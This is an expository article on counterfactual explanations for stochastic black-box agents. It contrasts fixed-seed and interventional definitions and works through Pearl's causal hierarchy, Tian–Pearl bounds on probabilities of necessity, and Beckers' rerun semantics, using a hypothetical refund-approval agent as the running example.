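# Counterfactual explanations of random black-box agents: fixed seeds or interventional probabilities

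## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what changes when the agent acts at random?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have been enough. Researchers first developed the idea for systems that classify documents or score credit applications, where the same input always produces the same answer. Many of the systems that now need explaining are agents, which take inputs and choose actions, often over many steps. Some are language models with access to tools such as a company's order database, and others are policies trained by trial and error through reinforcement learning. The agent is often a black box to the person who wants the explanation, meaning they can run it on inputs of their choosing but cannot inspect its internals. Counterfactual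 explanations suit black-box agents because they need only inputs and outputs. However, many agents act partly at random, which complicates these explanations.

### The deterministic case

The loan example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000 and everything else had stayed the same. People can make and use that statement without knowing how the bank's model weighs income.

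An income of a million would also have secured the loan, so the definition needs some notion of a small change. Wachter and colleagues ask for the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs, which requires a measure of distance. Their results depended heavily on the measure they chose. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then searched for the closest change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With squared Euclidean distance, one student's prior grade average changed from 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible. When they instead divided each change by the typical spread of that feature and added up the results, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the entrance exam score changed, from 48 to 32.4.

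There is another way to make "smallest" precise, and it does without a distance. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, build on earlier work by Martens and Provost and require an explanation to be causal and irreducible. Suppose a system C gives the decision c for an input I. Take a set E of features of that input, and let I′(E) be the same input with those features reset to values chosen beforehand, such as the population average. Then E is an explanation if

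- C(I′(E)) ≠ c, so that resetting the whole set changes the decision, and
- C(I′(E′)) = c for every proper subset E′ of E, so that no part of the change would do alone.

From here on, "smallest" means irreducible. For a yes-or-no decision, the closest change under a summed distance like the one above is always irreducible, because dropping an unnecessary part would give a closer one. But an irreducible change isn't always the closest, since one decision can have several irreducible explanations of very different sizes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give three for a single credit denial: the loan amount was above average, the applicant's income was below average, and both ends of the applicant's credit-score range were below average. In the third, both ends have to change to change the decision.

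They also construct a case in which the decision flips only when two features change together. A system returns yes when the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ is at least 1. All three features equal 1, so the score is 22. Setting either A₁ or A₂ alone to zero lowers the score to 11, which is still a yes. Setting both to zero lowers it to 0 and flips the decision, so {A₁, A₂} is the only explanation. A₃ never affects the decision, even though SHAP, a popular method for dividing a score among features, gives it the largest weight (10, against 6 for each of the others).

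Counterfactual explanation depends on being able to change an input and see how the output changes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that causes are easier to establish in computer systems than in nature, because anyone with access to the system can do this.

### Why one changed output proves little

Gajcin and Dusparic argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the definition cannot be applied directly to agents that take a series of actions and pursue goals. Randomness creates a more basic problem, which arises even with a single decision. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. If someone had reworded a sentence of the instructions between those two runs, the rewording would have seemed to cause the difference.

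An invented example, which later sections also use, shows how badly this can mislead. A shop uses a language-model agent to handle refund requests. One customer's message contains the sentence "I have been a customer for ten years". The agent approves the refund in 80% of runs on this message. If only that sentence is removed, it approves the refund in 30% of runs.

Suppose the agent approved the refund and an investigator wants to know why. The investigator deletes the sentence, runs the agent once and gets a refusal. By the deterministic definition, this shows that the sentence explains the approval, but the unedited message would also have produced a refusal one time in five. If the investigator tried ten edits that have no effect, such as replacing "Hello" with "Hi", and ran the agent once for each, the chance that at least one would seem to flip the decision is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.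 The investigator could also wrongly conclude after one run that the sentence was irrelevant, because the agent still approves the refund three times in ten without it.

The irreducibility condition has the same problem. Suppose two sentences affect the decision only when both are deleted, so deleting either one alone leaves the approval rate at 80%. Testing each single deletion with one run confirms irreducibility only if both runs end in approval, which happens 64% of the time. The other 36% of the time, a good explanation fails the check by chance.

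Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) encountered this problem in real outputs in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and scored the sentiment of each story. Most stories were negative, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, though a fair number of stories were still negative. One can therefore claim that removing "horrible" moves the average past zero, but not that it changes the sentiment from negative to positive. Goethals and colleagues accordingly redefine an explanation as an irreducible set of prompt elements whose removal moves some score, computed over many outputs, past a threshold. The explanation then depends on which score and threshold the user picks. If the user had required that very negative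 stories almost never occur, "horrible" might not have counted as an explanation.

### Where the randomness comes from, and who controls it

Whether an investigator could learn more than averages depends on what the chance events are and who controls them. In agents built on language models, these events come from token sampling, the hardware and software that serve the model, and the environment, including its tools.

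Token sampling is the best understood source of randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy support agent that chooses its next step with probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a clarifying question and 0.019 for denying the request. The software lays these out as intervals on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a number in that range. A draw of 0.50 means the agent looks up the order, and a draw of 0.70 means it escalates. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes its whole sequence of values from a starting number called the seed. Whoever runs the model can fix the seed to replay the draws, or set the temperature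 to zero, which makes the software take the most likely token every time.

Customers of a hosted model can control its randomness only through the settings the provider allows. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed setting that gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. A user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the setting is now deprecated in one interface and missing from another. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any values that callers set for temperature and the two other common sampling controls.

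The serving system adds its own variation even at temperature zero. Computers round their sums at each step, so the order of addition can alter the last digits of a result. That order depends on how the server batches requests from many customers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digits can swap two tokens that are nearly tied for first place, so that the same prompt yields a different text depending on which other requests are in its batch. Customers cannot choose those other requests, but the server's operator can remove the variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), drawing on a 2025 finding by Thinking Machines Lab, treats exact reproducibility as an engineering problem that operators can solve with some loss of speed.

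The environment can also change between runs. Other people update databases, web pages change, clocks advance, services time out, and a human may give a different answer. Fixing a seed doesn't prevent any of this. The agent's developer can often freeze the environment for testing by recording what each tool returned and replaying it. For a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulator, the developer may also control the environment's random draws, but the shop's customer has no control over any part of the environment.

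Small differences from any of these sources can grow, because the agent reads its earlier output and the results of its earlier actions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks in twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. Repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different solution strategies. Even at temperature zero, the share of tasks one agent solved varied from 19.8% to 25.2% between runs, which Bjarnason and colleagues attribute to a combination of the serving software and the environment.

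Batch effects are not strictly random, and an operator with complete logs could reconstruct them. But a customer who can neither record nor set them has to treat them as random. Whether an agent's randomness is uncontrolled therefore depends on who is asking for the explanation.

### Three levels of question

Statisticians and computer scientists have a standard notation for systems like this, the structural causal model. It consists of a set of equations and a probability distribution for their noise terms. Each equation gives one variable as a deterministic function of its direct causes and a noise term, so all the chance is in the noise. For the refund agent, let X be 1 if the sentence is in the message and 0 otherwise, let Y be 1 if the agent approves the refund, and let u stand for every chance value in the run: sampling draws, batch effects, and what the tools happened to return. With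 the rest of the message held constant, the agent is a function Y = f(X, u), so X and u together determine whether it approves. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) writes whole multi-step runs in this form, with an equation for the model's choice at each step.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of question that one can put to such a model.

The observational question is how often messages that contain the sentence get a refund. The shop can calculate this from its logs, but doing so compares different customers. People who mention having been customers for ten years may also have tidier order histories, so their logged approval rate might be 90% even though putting the sentence in this particular message gives an 80% chance of approval.

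Intervening means putting the sentence in or taking it out, and the do-operator expresses how often the agent would then approve the message. do(X = 0) replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant 0 and leaves the other equations as they are. In the example, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 0.3. Anyone who can run the agent can estimate these probabilities by editing the message and doing enough fresh runs. An auditor who has only logs usually compares cases that share the relevant background characteristics and then averages over those characteristics, as *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) sets out. This works only if the auditor knows which characteristics are relevant.

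The agent approved this customer's refund on Tuesday. Would it have refused in that same run without the sentence? Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to narrow down the noise. Since the agent approved, u cannot be among the fifth of draws that lead to refusal with the sentence in place. Action deletes the sentence. Prediction applies f to the remaining draws and counts how many now end in refusal. This last step requires the value of f for each draw, which cannot be worked out from the figures 80% and 30%. Galhotra and colleagues note that queries of this kind cannot in general be written with the do-operator.

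A medical example in a 2025 tutorial from MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, shows that the levels can lead to opposite conclusions. A treatment prevents blindness in 99% of patients, all of whom would go blind without it. The other 1% have a rare condition and go blind only if treated. Treating everybody leaves 1% blind, compared with 99% if nobody is treated, so the intervention is clearly a good one. But a patient who went blind after the treatment must have the rare condition, and would have kept their sight if the doctor had done nothing.

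The same tutorial notes that counterfactual explanations, despite the name, answer interventional questions, because they report what the system predicts when the features are set to new values. In a deterministic system, interventional and counterfactual questions have the same answer, since there is no noise to carry over from the original run. With a random agent the answers can differ, so one has to choose which question to ask. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) chooses the interventional one. It considers an outcome that occurs only when a cause X coincides with much rarer noise. Removing X would have prevented the outcome in every case where it occurred, but X has no effect in nearly all other cases. The paper accepts that the single case is of interest, but prefers probabilities because they generalise and are easier to prove wrong.

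"The sentence caused the refund" can be a claim about one run, meaning that the agent would have refused on Tuesday if the sentence had been missing and every chance event had gone the same way. An edit that passes this test is a fixed-seed explanation. The claim can also mean that, over fresh runs, the agent approves the refund more often with the sentence (80%) than without it (30%). This is an interventional explanation, and it can be true even if the agent would have approved the refund on Tuesday without the sentence.

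## How do fixed-seed and interventional explanations differ?

Even if nobody can recover the random draws from Tuesday's run, we can ask how likely it is that the approval depended on the sentence. The approval rates, 80% with the sentence and 30% without it, bound this probability but do not determine it.

### The definitions

Let x be the customer's original message and x* the same message without the sentence. As before, f(x, u) is the agent's decision on x under the chance values u, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

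- The single-run claim is that f(x, u) ≠ f(x*, u) for the u that actually occurred.
- The flip probability is P(f(x*, u) = 0 | f(x, u) = 1), the chance that the agent would have refused the edited message, given that it approved the original.
- The interventional difference is P(Y = 1 | do(x)) − P(Y = 1 | do(x*)), the approval rate with the sentence minus the approval rate without it.

The single-run claim is either true or false. The flip probability is the share of draws for which that claim holds, among draws that lead to an approval of the original message. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all such quantities from the function f and the distribution of u. The interventional difference can be computed from the agent's decisions on one message at a time, but the flip probability requires its decisions on both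 messages under the same u, which an ordinary run doesn't provide.

A fixed-seed explanation is then an irreducible edit for which the single-run claim is true, and an interventional explanation is an irreducible edit that moves the approval probability by a stated amount or past a threshold. Deleting the sentence is an interventional explanation if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 20%. The fixed-seed definition needs no threshold, but its result can change from run to run. If the customer sent the same message twice and got two refunds, the sentence might explain one but not the other.

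In *Comment*, a reply to the statistician Philip Dawid, Pearl illustrates the distinction with an everyday example. Asking whether aspirin will help a headache is different from asking whether aspirin was the reason a headache went away.

### What two approval rates allow

However many chance events u includes, almost all of the detail drops out here. With two messages and two possible decisions, Pearl notes, any value of u must belong to one of only four types. The agent approves both messages, refuses both, approves only the original, or approves only the edited one. A two-by-two table therefore covers every case:

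| | Approves without the sentence | Refuses without the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves with the sentence | 0.3 − t | 0.5 + t | 0.8 |
| Refuses with the sentence | t | 0.2 − t | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Fresh runs show the totals but not the four inner cells, because each run uses its draws on only one message. Since the cells must add up to the totals, one unknown number, t, determines all four. This number is the share of draws under which the agent refuses the original message but would approve the edited one. For these draws, removing the sentence would cause a refund.

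No cell can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.2. Removal reverses an approval in a fraction 0.5 + t of all draws, which is between 0.5 and 0.7. The agent approves the original message in 0.8 of all draws, so the flip probability is (0.5 + t)/0.8, which is between 0.625 and 0.875.

The interventional difference is the share of draws in which removal loses a refund minus the share in which removal gains one, or (0.5 + t) − t. The unknown t cancels, leaving 0.5. More runs would give more precise estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 but would not narrow the 0.625–0.875 range. Because gains offset losses, the difference can also understate how often removing the sentence changes the decision. Removal changes it in 0.5 + 2t of all draws, which is between 50% and 90%.

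A value of t amounts to a coupling, a rule for which draws under one message go with which draws under the other. Three couplings for the refund agent give these results:

| Coupling | t | Approvals that removal would have reversed | Refusals that removal would have turned into refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal never causes a refund | 0 | 62.5% | 0% |
| Outcomes are independent | 0.06 | 70% | 30% |
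| Removal causes as many refunds as possible | 0.2 | 87.5% | 100% |

Independence means that the agent's decision on the original message carries no information about what it would have decided on the edited one. The two probabilities then multiply, so the agent approves with the sentence and refuses without it in 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of draws. Among the draws where it approves the original message, it would therefore refuse the edited one in 0.56/0.8 = 0.7, which is also the chance that a fresh run on the edited message ends in refusal. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, defends independence as the right assumption for inherently random systems, though what such a counterfactual means is disputed.

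The last column concerns a different customer, who included the sentence and was refused. The probability that this customer would have got the refund without the sentence is t/0.2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The two approval rates therefore put no limit on the answer for a refusal, although we can infer a good deal from them about an approval. Even though the sentence raises the approval rate by 50 percentage points, it's possible that every customer the agent refused with it would have got the refund without it.

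More generally, let p be the approval rate on the original message and q the rate on the edited one. The flip probability then lies between max(0, p − q)/p and min(p, 1 − q)/p. The width of this range is min(p, 1 − p, q, 1 − q)/p. For the refund agent, the minimum is 0.2 and p is 0.8, so the width is 0.25.

### Necessity and sufficiency

These limits were known long before anyone applied them to language models. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines three quantities for an event x that may have caused an outcome y. The probability of necessity is the chance that y would not have happened without x, given that both happened. For an approved refund, it is the flip probability. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that x would have produced y, given that neither happened. For the refund agent, this is the chance that putting the sentence back would turn a refusal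 of the edited message into an approval, which is (0.5 + t)/0.7, or between about 0.71 and 1. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that y would happen with x and would not happen without it, which for the agent is the cell 0.5 + t.

Tian and Pearl derived their bounds by treating the unknown cells as variables in an optimisation problem and finding the largest and smallest values that fit the data. They showed that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can tighten them without further assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still starts from these bounds and examines what extra knowledge about causal structure would tighten them.

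The lower bound equals 1 − q/p, so it exceeds one half whenever the edit cuts the approval rate by more than half. Courts have often applied a version of this rule to harmful exposures, holding a defendant responsible if the exposure more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl consider this a conservative reading of the "more probable than not" standard, provided nothing else confounds the comparison. The refund agent meets this threshold, since removing the sentence lowers its approval rate from 0.8 to 0.3. If the rate fell only to 0.5, the flip probability would lie between 0.375 and 0.625, and an investigator could not say whether a given approval probably depended on the sentence.

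The bounds assume that the draws do not depend on which message the agent receives. This holds when an investigator edits the message and runs the agent, but it often fails with medical data, and Tian and Pearl show that the failure can be useful. In their invented lawsuit, a randomised trial finds 16 deaths per 1,000 people who take a drug and 14 per 1,000 who don't. The trial alone shows only that the drug was necessary for at least 12.5% of the deaths among people who took it. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 per 1,000 users and 28 per 1,000 non-users die. Half of this population are non-users, so their deaths come to 14 per 1,000 of the whole population, which is as many as would die if nobody took the drug. No user would therefore have died without it, so the probability of necessity is exactly 1 and the drug killed the patient in the lawsuit.

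For sampling noise, a shop learns nothing beyond the two rates by combining logs of the same message with test runs in this way. The method works for patients because their choices carry information about their condition. A customer writes the message before the software makes any sampling draws, so the choice to mention ten years as a customer carries no information about those draws. Chance events that customers can learn of beforehand, such as an outage in the order database, would be an exception.

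Patients and agents also differ in whether the flip probability can guide later decisions. Pearl argues that a claim about a past headache is testable, because someone whom aspirin has helped once should be more likely than average to benefit again. This assumes that the person stays much the same. Tian and Pearl state that using these probabilities to guide future decisions requires u to remain constant, as a patient's genes do, and they give quantum systems as the standard exception. An agent with fresh draws on every run also fails this condition. If Tuesday's customer sends the message again on Wednesday without the sentence, the chance of a refusal is 70%, whether Tuesday's flip probability was 0.625 or 0.875. The flip probability concerns only what produced Tuesday's refund, so it doesn't help the customer decide what to write next.

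Galhotra and colleagues use the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency directly as explanations of black-box decisions. In their loan example, an approved applicant has a necessity score of 53% for credit history, meaning there is a 53% chance that the algorithm would have refused the loan if that history had been worse. A refused applicant has a sufficiency score of 28% for the purpose of the loan, meaning there is a 28% chance that the algorithm would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked to borrow for furniture. Estimating these scores from data as single numbers, not ranges, requires an assumption about the missing cell of the table.

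### Could removing the sentence cause a refund?

The assumption is monotonicity, which for the refund agent means that removing the sentence never turns a refusal into an approval, so f(x*, u) ≤ f(x, u) for every u. Then t is 0 and the flip probability is exactly 0.625, the bottom of the range. Someone who wrongly assumes monotonicity will therefore understate how often approvals depended on the sentence and overlook every customer who was refused because of it.

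Epidemiologists call the monotonicity assumption "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. Galhotra and colleagues adapt it to algorithms, where it means that raising an attribute's value never changes a decision from positive to negative. This is plausible for a bank's scoring formula, which the bank can design so that a better credit history never lowers the score. If an attribute's values have no natural order, Galhotra and colleagues infer one by comparing the algorithm's outputs. With a random agent, this comparison shows which message has the higher approval rate, but not whether that message does at least as well under each individual draw, as monotonicity requires.

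Pearl says that data can refute monotonicity, and this is true for patients. If monotonicity holds, the overall outcome rate in the observational data must lie between the two experimental rates, and sometimes it does not. But this test cannot detect violations by an agent whose draws are independent of the message. Among logged cases that differ only in the sentence, the overall approval rate is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.3, so it always lies between them. The agent would pass the test even if t were 0.2.

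The remaining arguments for monotonicity rely on how the agent works. Suppose that a single random number between 0 and 1 settles the decision, and that the software always assigns the lowest part of that range to "approve". The agent approves if the number is below 0.8 when the sentence is included, and below 0.3 when it is not. Any number that leads to approval without the sentence also leads to approval with it, so this agent is monotone by construction.

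If the software puts the more likely action first, the agent still approves on draws below 0.8 when the sentence is present. Without the sentence, refusal is more likely and comes first, so the agent refuses on draws below 0.7 and approves on the rest. Removing the sentence therefore turns an approval into a refusal on draws below 0.7, changes nothing between 0.7 and 0.8, and turns a refusal into an approval on the remaining 0.2 of draws. The flip probability, given an approval with the sentence, is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, the top of the range.

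Both versions of the software approve 80% and 30% of the time, so nobody could distinguish them through fresh runs, however many they made. An online forum post, *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, makes the general point that one can physically build the same probabilities out of different mixtures of functions. Whether a one-draw agent is monotone therefore depends on a detail of the software that its provider could change without any customer noticing.

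Most language-model agents make many draws before they decide, which further weakens the case for monotonicity. With the sentence, the agent might take the customer's word for the ten years, go straight to the return deadline and refuse. Without it, the same draws might lead the agent to look up the account, find a long and tidy order history, and approve. A single such u violates monotonicity. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024), which develops estimators for the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, relies on either monotonicity or a form of independence to get exact values, and acknowledges that both may fail in practice.

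An investigator can narrow the range of the flip probability without assuming that t is exactly 0. This probability equals 0.625 + 1.25t. If there were good reason to think that removal causes a refund in at most 4% of draws, the flip probability would lie between 0.625 and 0.675. A developer who can replay the draws with both messages can estimate t instead of assuming a value or a bound.

### When equal rates hide opposite effects

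The two definitions differ most when the interventional difference is zero. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 50% of patients survive whether or not they take a treatment. The counterfactual question is whether a patient who took it and died would have lived without it.

Two models can have identical observational and experimental rates but differ on whether a treatment caused a particular death. In the first model, something like a coin toss decides who survives and the treatment has no effect, so a treated patient who died would have died anyway. In the second, patients whose coin lands heads survive only if treated, and those whose coin lands tails survive only if untreated. A treated patient who died must therefore have had tails and would have lived without the treatment. The probability that the treatment was to blame is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

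The same can happen with a prompt. Suppose an agent approves a borderline refund request half the time, whether it opens with "Hello" or "Hi". The interventional difference is zero, so the greeting does not count as an explanation at any threshold. But all four totals in the table are 0.5, so t can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The greeting never changes a decision at t = 0 and changes every decision at t = 0.5, where each customer who wrote "Hello" and got a refund would have lost it by writing "Hi". If the outcomes are independent, the greeting changes the decision in half of all draws.

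Bareinboim and colleagues prove that interventional probabilities almost never settle all counterfactual questions, so the problem is not limited to examples with round numbers. If a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its interventional probabilities settle all these questions is zero. The two rates don't have to be equal either. Beckers constructs pairs of models with unequal rates in which the flip probability is again 1 or 0. By the bounds above, this is possible whenever removing the sentence does not lower the approval rate and the two rates add up to at most 1. For example, if an agent approves 30% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, the sentence makes approval less likely overall, but every approval given with the sentence might still have depended on it.

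Two treatments with the same average survival rate can still differ in important ways. The tutorial from MPI-SWS compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A has a 60% chance of curing a patient and otherwise has no effect. Treatment B has an 80% chance of curing a patient and a 20% chance of killing them. Both give 80% survival, an interventional difference of 30 percentage points from no treatment. Doctors would prefer A because it never kills anyone who would have lived. If B is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would not, 10% of all patients die from it but would have survived untreated. In the table, t is 0 for A and 0.1 for B.

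### Which claims follow from which

If an edit has a nonzero interventional difference, it must change the decision under some draws. When the approval rates with and without the edit are p and q, the decision changes in at least a fraction |p − q| of all draws. An edit that changes nothing under any draw therefore has an interventional difference of zero. But the greeting example shows that an edit with zero difference can still change the decision under some draws.

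An interventional difference also does not imply the single-run claim. Even with a gap of 50 points, between 12.5% and 37.5% of the refund agent's approvals would still have happened if the sentence had been removed. The sentence is therefore an interventional explanation of the approvals as a group, but not a fixed-seed explanation of every approval.

Finding a flip in one run is even weaker evidence about the rates, because it shows only that such draws exist, not how common they are or whether the edit tends to push decisions in that direction. Suppose a developer replays a refusal with the same draws but without the sentence, and gets an approval. The developer has found one of the draws that make up t. If the outcomes with and without the sentence are independent, such draws are 6% of the total, and removing the sentence from messages in general would still lower the approval rate from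 80% to 30%. If monotonicity holds, all flips go the same way, so the interventional difference equals the share of draws that flip.

For a deterministic agent, the definitions coincide. Beckers (2025) notes in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the undisputed way to find a counterfactual output in that case is to run the edited prompt.

The agent doesn't have to be fully deterministic for the range of the flip probability to narrow to a single value. This happens whenever any of the four totals is zero, but what it establishes depends on which total it is. If the agent never approves the edited message, every approval of the original would have flipped under the edit, even if the agent approves the original only 80% of the time. If it always approves the edited message, no approval would have flipped. In both cases the interventional probability settles the single-run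 claim for any approval, without recovering the draws. If instead the agent always approves the original and approves the edited message 30% of the time, the flip probability is exactly 0.7 under every coupling, because a certain approval carries no information about u. Whether a particular approval would have flipped remains unknown.

The bounds also change smoothly, so rates near 0 or 1 give bounds nearly as tight as rates of exactly 0 or 1. With approval rates of 99% and 2%, the flip probability lies between about 0.980 and 0.990, and the choice of coupling hardly matters. An investigator without access to the draws can therefore make a stronger claim about a single run by looking for a larger edit. Suppose that removing both the sentence and the order number cuts the refund agent's approval rate from 80% to 2%. Then at least 97.5% of its approvals depended on one or both of those details,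 compared with at least 62.5% for the sentence alone. The explanation is less specific, though, because the investigator can no longer say which of the two details the approval depended on.

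## What would a random agent have done, if its input had been different?

Approval rates of 80% and 30% are consistent with many couplings, so they don't determine how likely it is that Tuesday's approval depended on the sentence. Beckers argues that this question has a single answer for a language model, which anyone can find by running the model on the changed prompt to see what it might have replied. Beckers calls this the simple semantics of counterfactuals, though "rerun semantics" is a more descriptive name. For the refund agent, it gives a 70% chance of refusal without the sentence, because 70% of fresh runs on the edited message end in refusal.

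With starred letters for the imagined run and plain letters for the actual one, the rule is

P\*(Y\* = y\* | Y = y, X = x, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*).

The actual output y appears only on the left, so it doesn't affect the answer. Beckers argues that whether the rule holds for a random model depends on what one takes a language model to be.

### Three readings of a language model

Taken literally, a language model and its pseudo-random generator form a deterministic program, whose output looks random only to people who don't know the seed. We can then apply Pearl's procedure directly by keeping the generator's numbers, changing the prompt and working out what the program would have written.

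The idealised reading treats each token as a random event with the probabilities that the network computed for it, and with no hidden number that determines the outcome. Beckers compares this with a standard way of describing probabilistic programs, which specifies the distributions a program samples from but not how the machine produces the samples.

In 2025, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues published methods for generating counterfactual text. Both groups chose to represent the model's sampling process with Gumbel-max sampling, which adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. They reuse the same noise when the prompt changes. This sampler preserves the model's output probabilities, but choosing it fixes one particular coupling between the outputs for the original and changed prompts. Beckers objects that this approach mixes the literal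 and idealised readings. It makes the sampler part of the causal model, which fits the literal reading, but it also assumes that one can swap the sampler and still have the same language model, which fits the idealised reading.

### Why a rerun is enough for a language model

Beckers favours the idealised reading and derives the rerun rule from a more general definition, which *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) developed for random systems of any kind. A nondeterministic causal model has variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a probability for each value of a variable given the values of its direct causes, and it needs no noise terms.

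Once a run has happened, Beckers updates these probabilities so that each variable's actual value has probability 1 given the causes that actually occurred. The probabilities given any other values of the causes stay the same. Beckers then sets the input to its new value and uses the updated probabilities to compute the distribution of everything that follows. The idea is that we can learn from a run what its own causes produced, but not what different causes would have produced.

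An event therefore keeps its actual outcome if all its direct causes keep their actual values. If any of them changes, the event's outcome is drawn again at random.

The proof for language models is short. A model writes one token at a time, and each token's probabilities depend on the whole prompt and every token written so far. The prompt is therefore a direct cause of every token, so changing a single word of it changes at least one cause of every token, even if the model happens to write the same text again. The first token then follows its ordinary distribution given the edited prompt, the second follows its ordinary distribution given the edited prompt and the new first token, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the distribution of a fresh run on the edited prompt.

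On this view there is often no fact about what a random system *would* have done. Beckers (2024) describes a patient who goes untreated and dies of a condition that always kills untreated patients, though treatment sometimes works. A structural causal model must include some hidden fact that settles whether treatment would have saved this patient. In a nondeterministic model, the patient might or might not have recovered with treatment, and no hidden fact settles which. Similarly, without the sentence, the agent in Tuesday's run might have refused (with probability 70%) or approved (30%), but it is not true that it would have refused, or that it would have approved.

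### The day of the run

Beckers argues against the literal reading with the example of a model that takes its seed from the clock. Suppose someone ran it on Tuesday. We can ask what it would most likely have written if the prompt had been different, and what it would most likely have written if, in addition, the day had been Wednesday. On the literal reading, these questions can have entirely different answers, although the day has nothing to do with the prompt or with anything the model learned in training.

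For example, the one-draw version of the refund agent approves when its draw is below 0.8 with the sentence, or below 0.3 without it. If the clock gives a draw of 0.25 on Tuesday, the agent would have approved the refund without the sentence too. If the draw is 0.5 on Wednesday, the approval depended on the sentence.

This is a good reason not to treat a fixed-seed answer as a fact about the model in general. It is a weaker objection to fixed-seed answers about one run, because the actual output depended on the clock just as much. If the clock had yielded 0.9 on Tuesday, the agent would have refused the original message. Someone asking why this run ended in approval may reasonably count the clock among the causes.

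The idealised reading is also hard to reconcile with *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, where Beckers restricts the theory to models whose variables all correspond to something real and that leave out no relevant cause. The pseudo-random number is real, and it helps cause the token. If we add it to the model, its causes are the seed and the state of the generator, not the prompt, so by Beckers's definition it keeps its actual value when the prompt changes. The definition then gives the fixed-seed answer.

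Beckers replies that people usually ignore the generator as an implementation detail. That is often sensible, but it makes the theorem depend on a choice about what to include. Leaving the number out is easy to justify for a customer of a hosted model, who will never see it, but harder for a developer who has the seed in a log file.

### What a rerun throws away

Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. want to change the prompt and hold everything else equal, which is what many people mean by a counterfactual. Rerun semantics does not provide this, because under it the observed output gives no information about what the agent would have output for the changed prompt.

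Suppose the agent approves 80% of the time whether a message begins with "Hello" or "Hi", and a customer who began with "Hello" got the refund. Under the rerun rule, there is a 20% chance that "Hi" would have led to a refusal. If the greeting stays the same, the chance is zero, because Beckers's definition keeps the actual outcome when nothing changes. A trivial edit therefore raises the chance of a different decision from 0 to 20%. In a more extreme example from Beckers, an outcome takes one of 1,000 values with equal probability, and the input has no influence on it. The rerun rule still gives a 99.9% chance that the outcome would have been different if the input had been different.

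A flip probability calculated by the rerun rule therefore mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of drawing again. It equals the refusal rate on the edited message, whatever the approval rate on the original. Subtracting the refusal rate on the original message isolates the effect of the edit, which is 70% − 20%, or 50 percentage points, for the sentence and zero for the greeting. These are the interventional differences, so under rerun semantics one still needs the interventional comparison to tell an edit that changes the refusal rate from one that doesn't.

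Beckers accepts that keeping the imagined output close to the actual one can be useful, for example to compare several models with fewer samples. But a search for counterfactual explanations looks for small edits that lead to very different outputs, and Beckers argues that a bias towards similar outputs makes these edits unnecessarily hard to find. However, the greeting example suggests that without this bias, the search will also find edits that have no effect.

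As a compromise, Beckers proposes adding the bias directly to rerun semantics, without a special sampler, by excluding certain outcomes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Chatzi and Ravfogel want this bias to be counterfactual stability, which forbids a switch to an outcome whose probability has not risen relative to that of the actual outcome. Removing the sentence makes refusal more likely and approval less likely, so a refusal can never turn into an approval. An approval may turn into a refusal, and the rule still puts the chance of this at 70%.

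However, these answers conflict with the measured rates. The agent approves the original message in 80% of runs. If 30% of those approvals survived the edit and no refusal became an approval, the agent would approve the edited message in 24% of runs, but it actually approves it in 30%, so no coupling can produce both these answers and the measured rates. A coupling that respects both stability and the measured rates gives a flip probability of 62.5%, not 70%.

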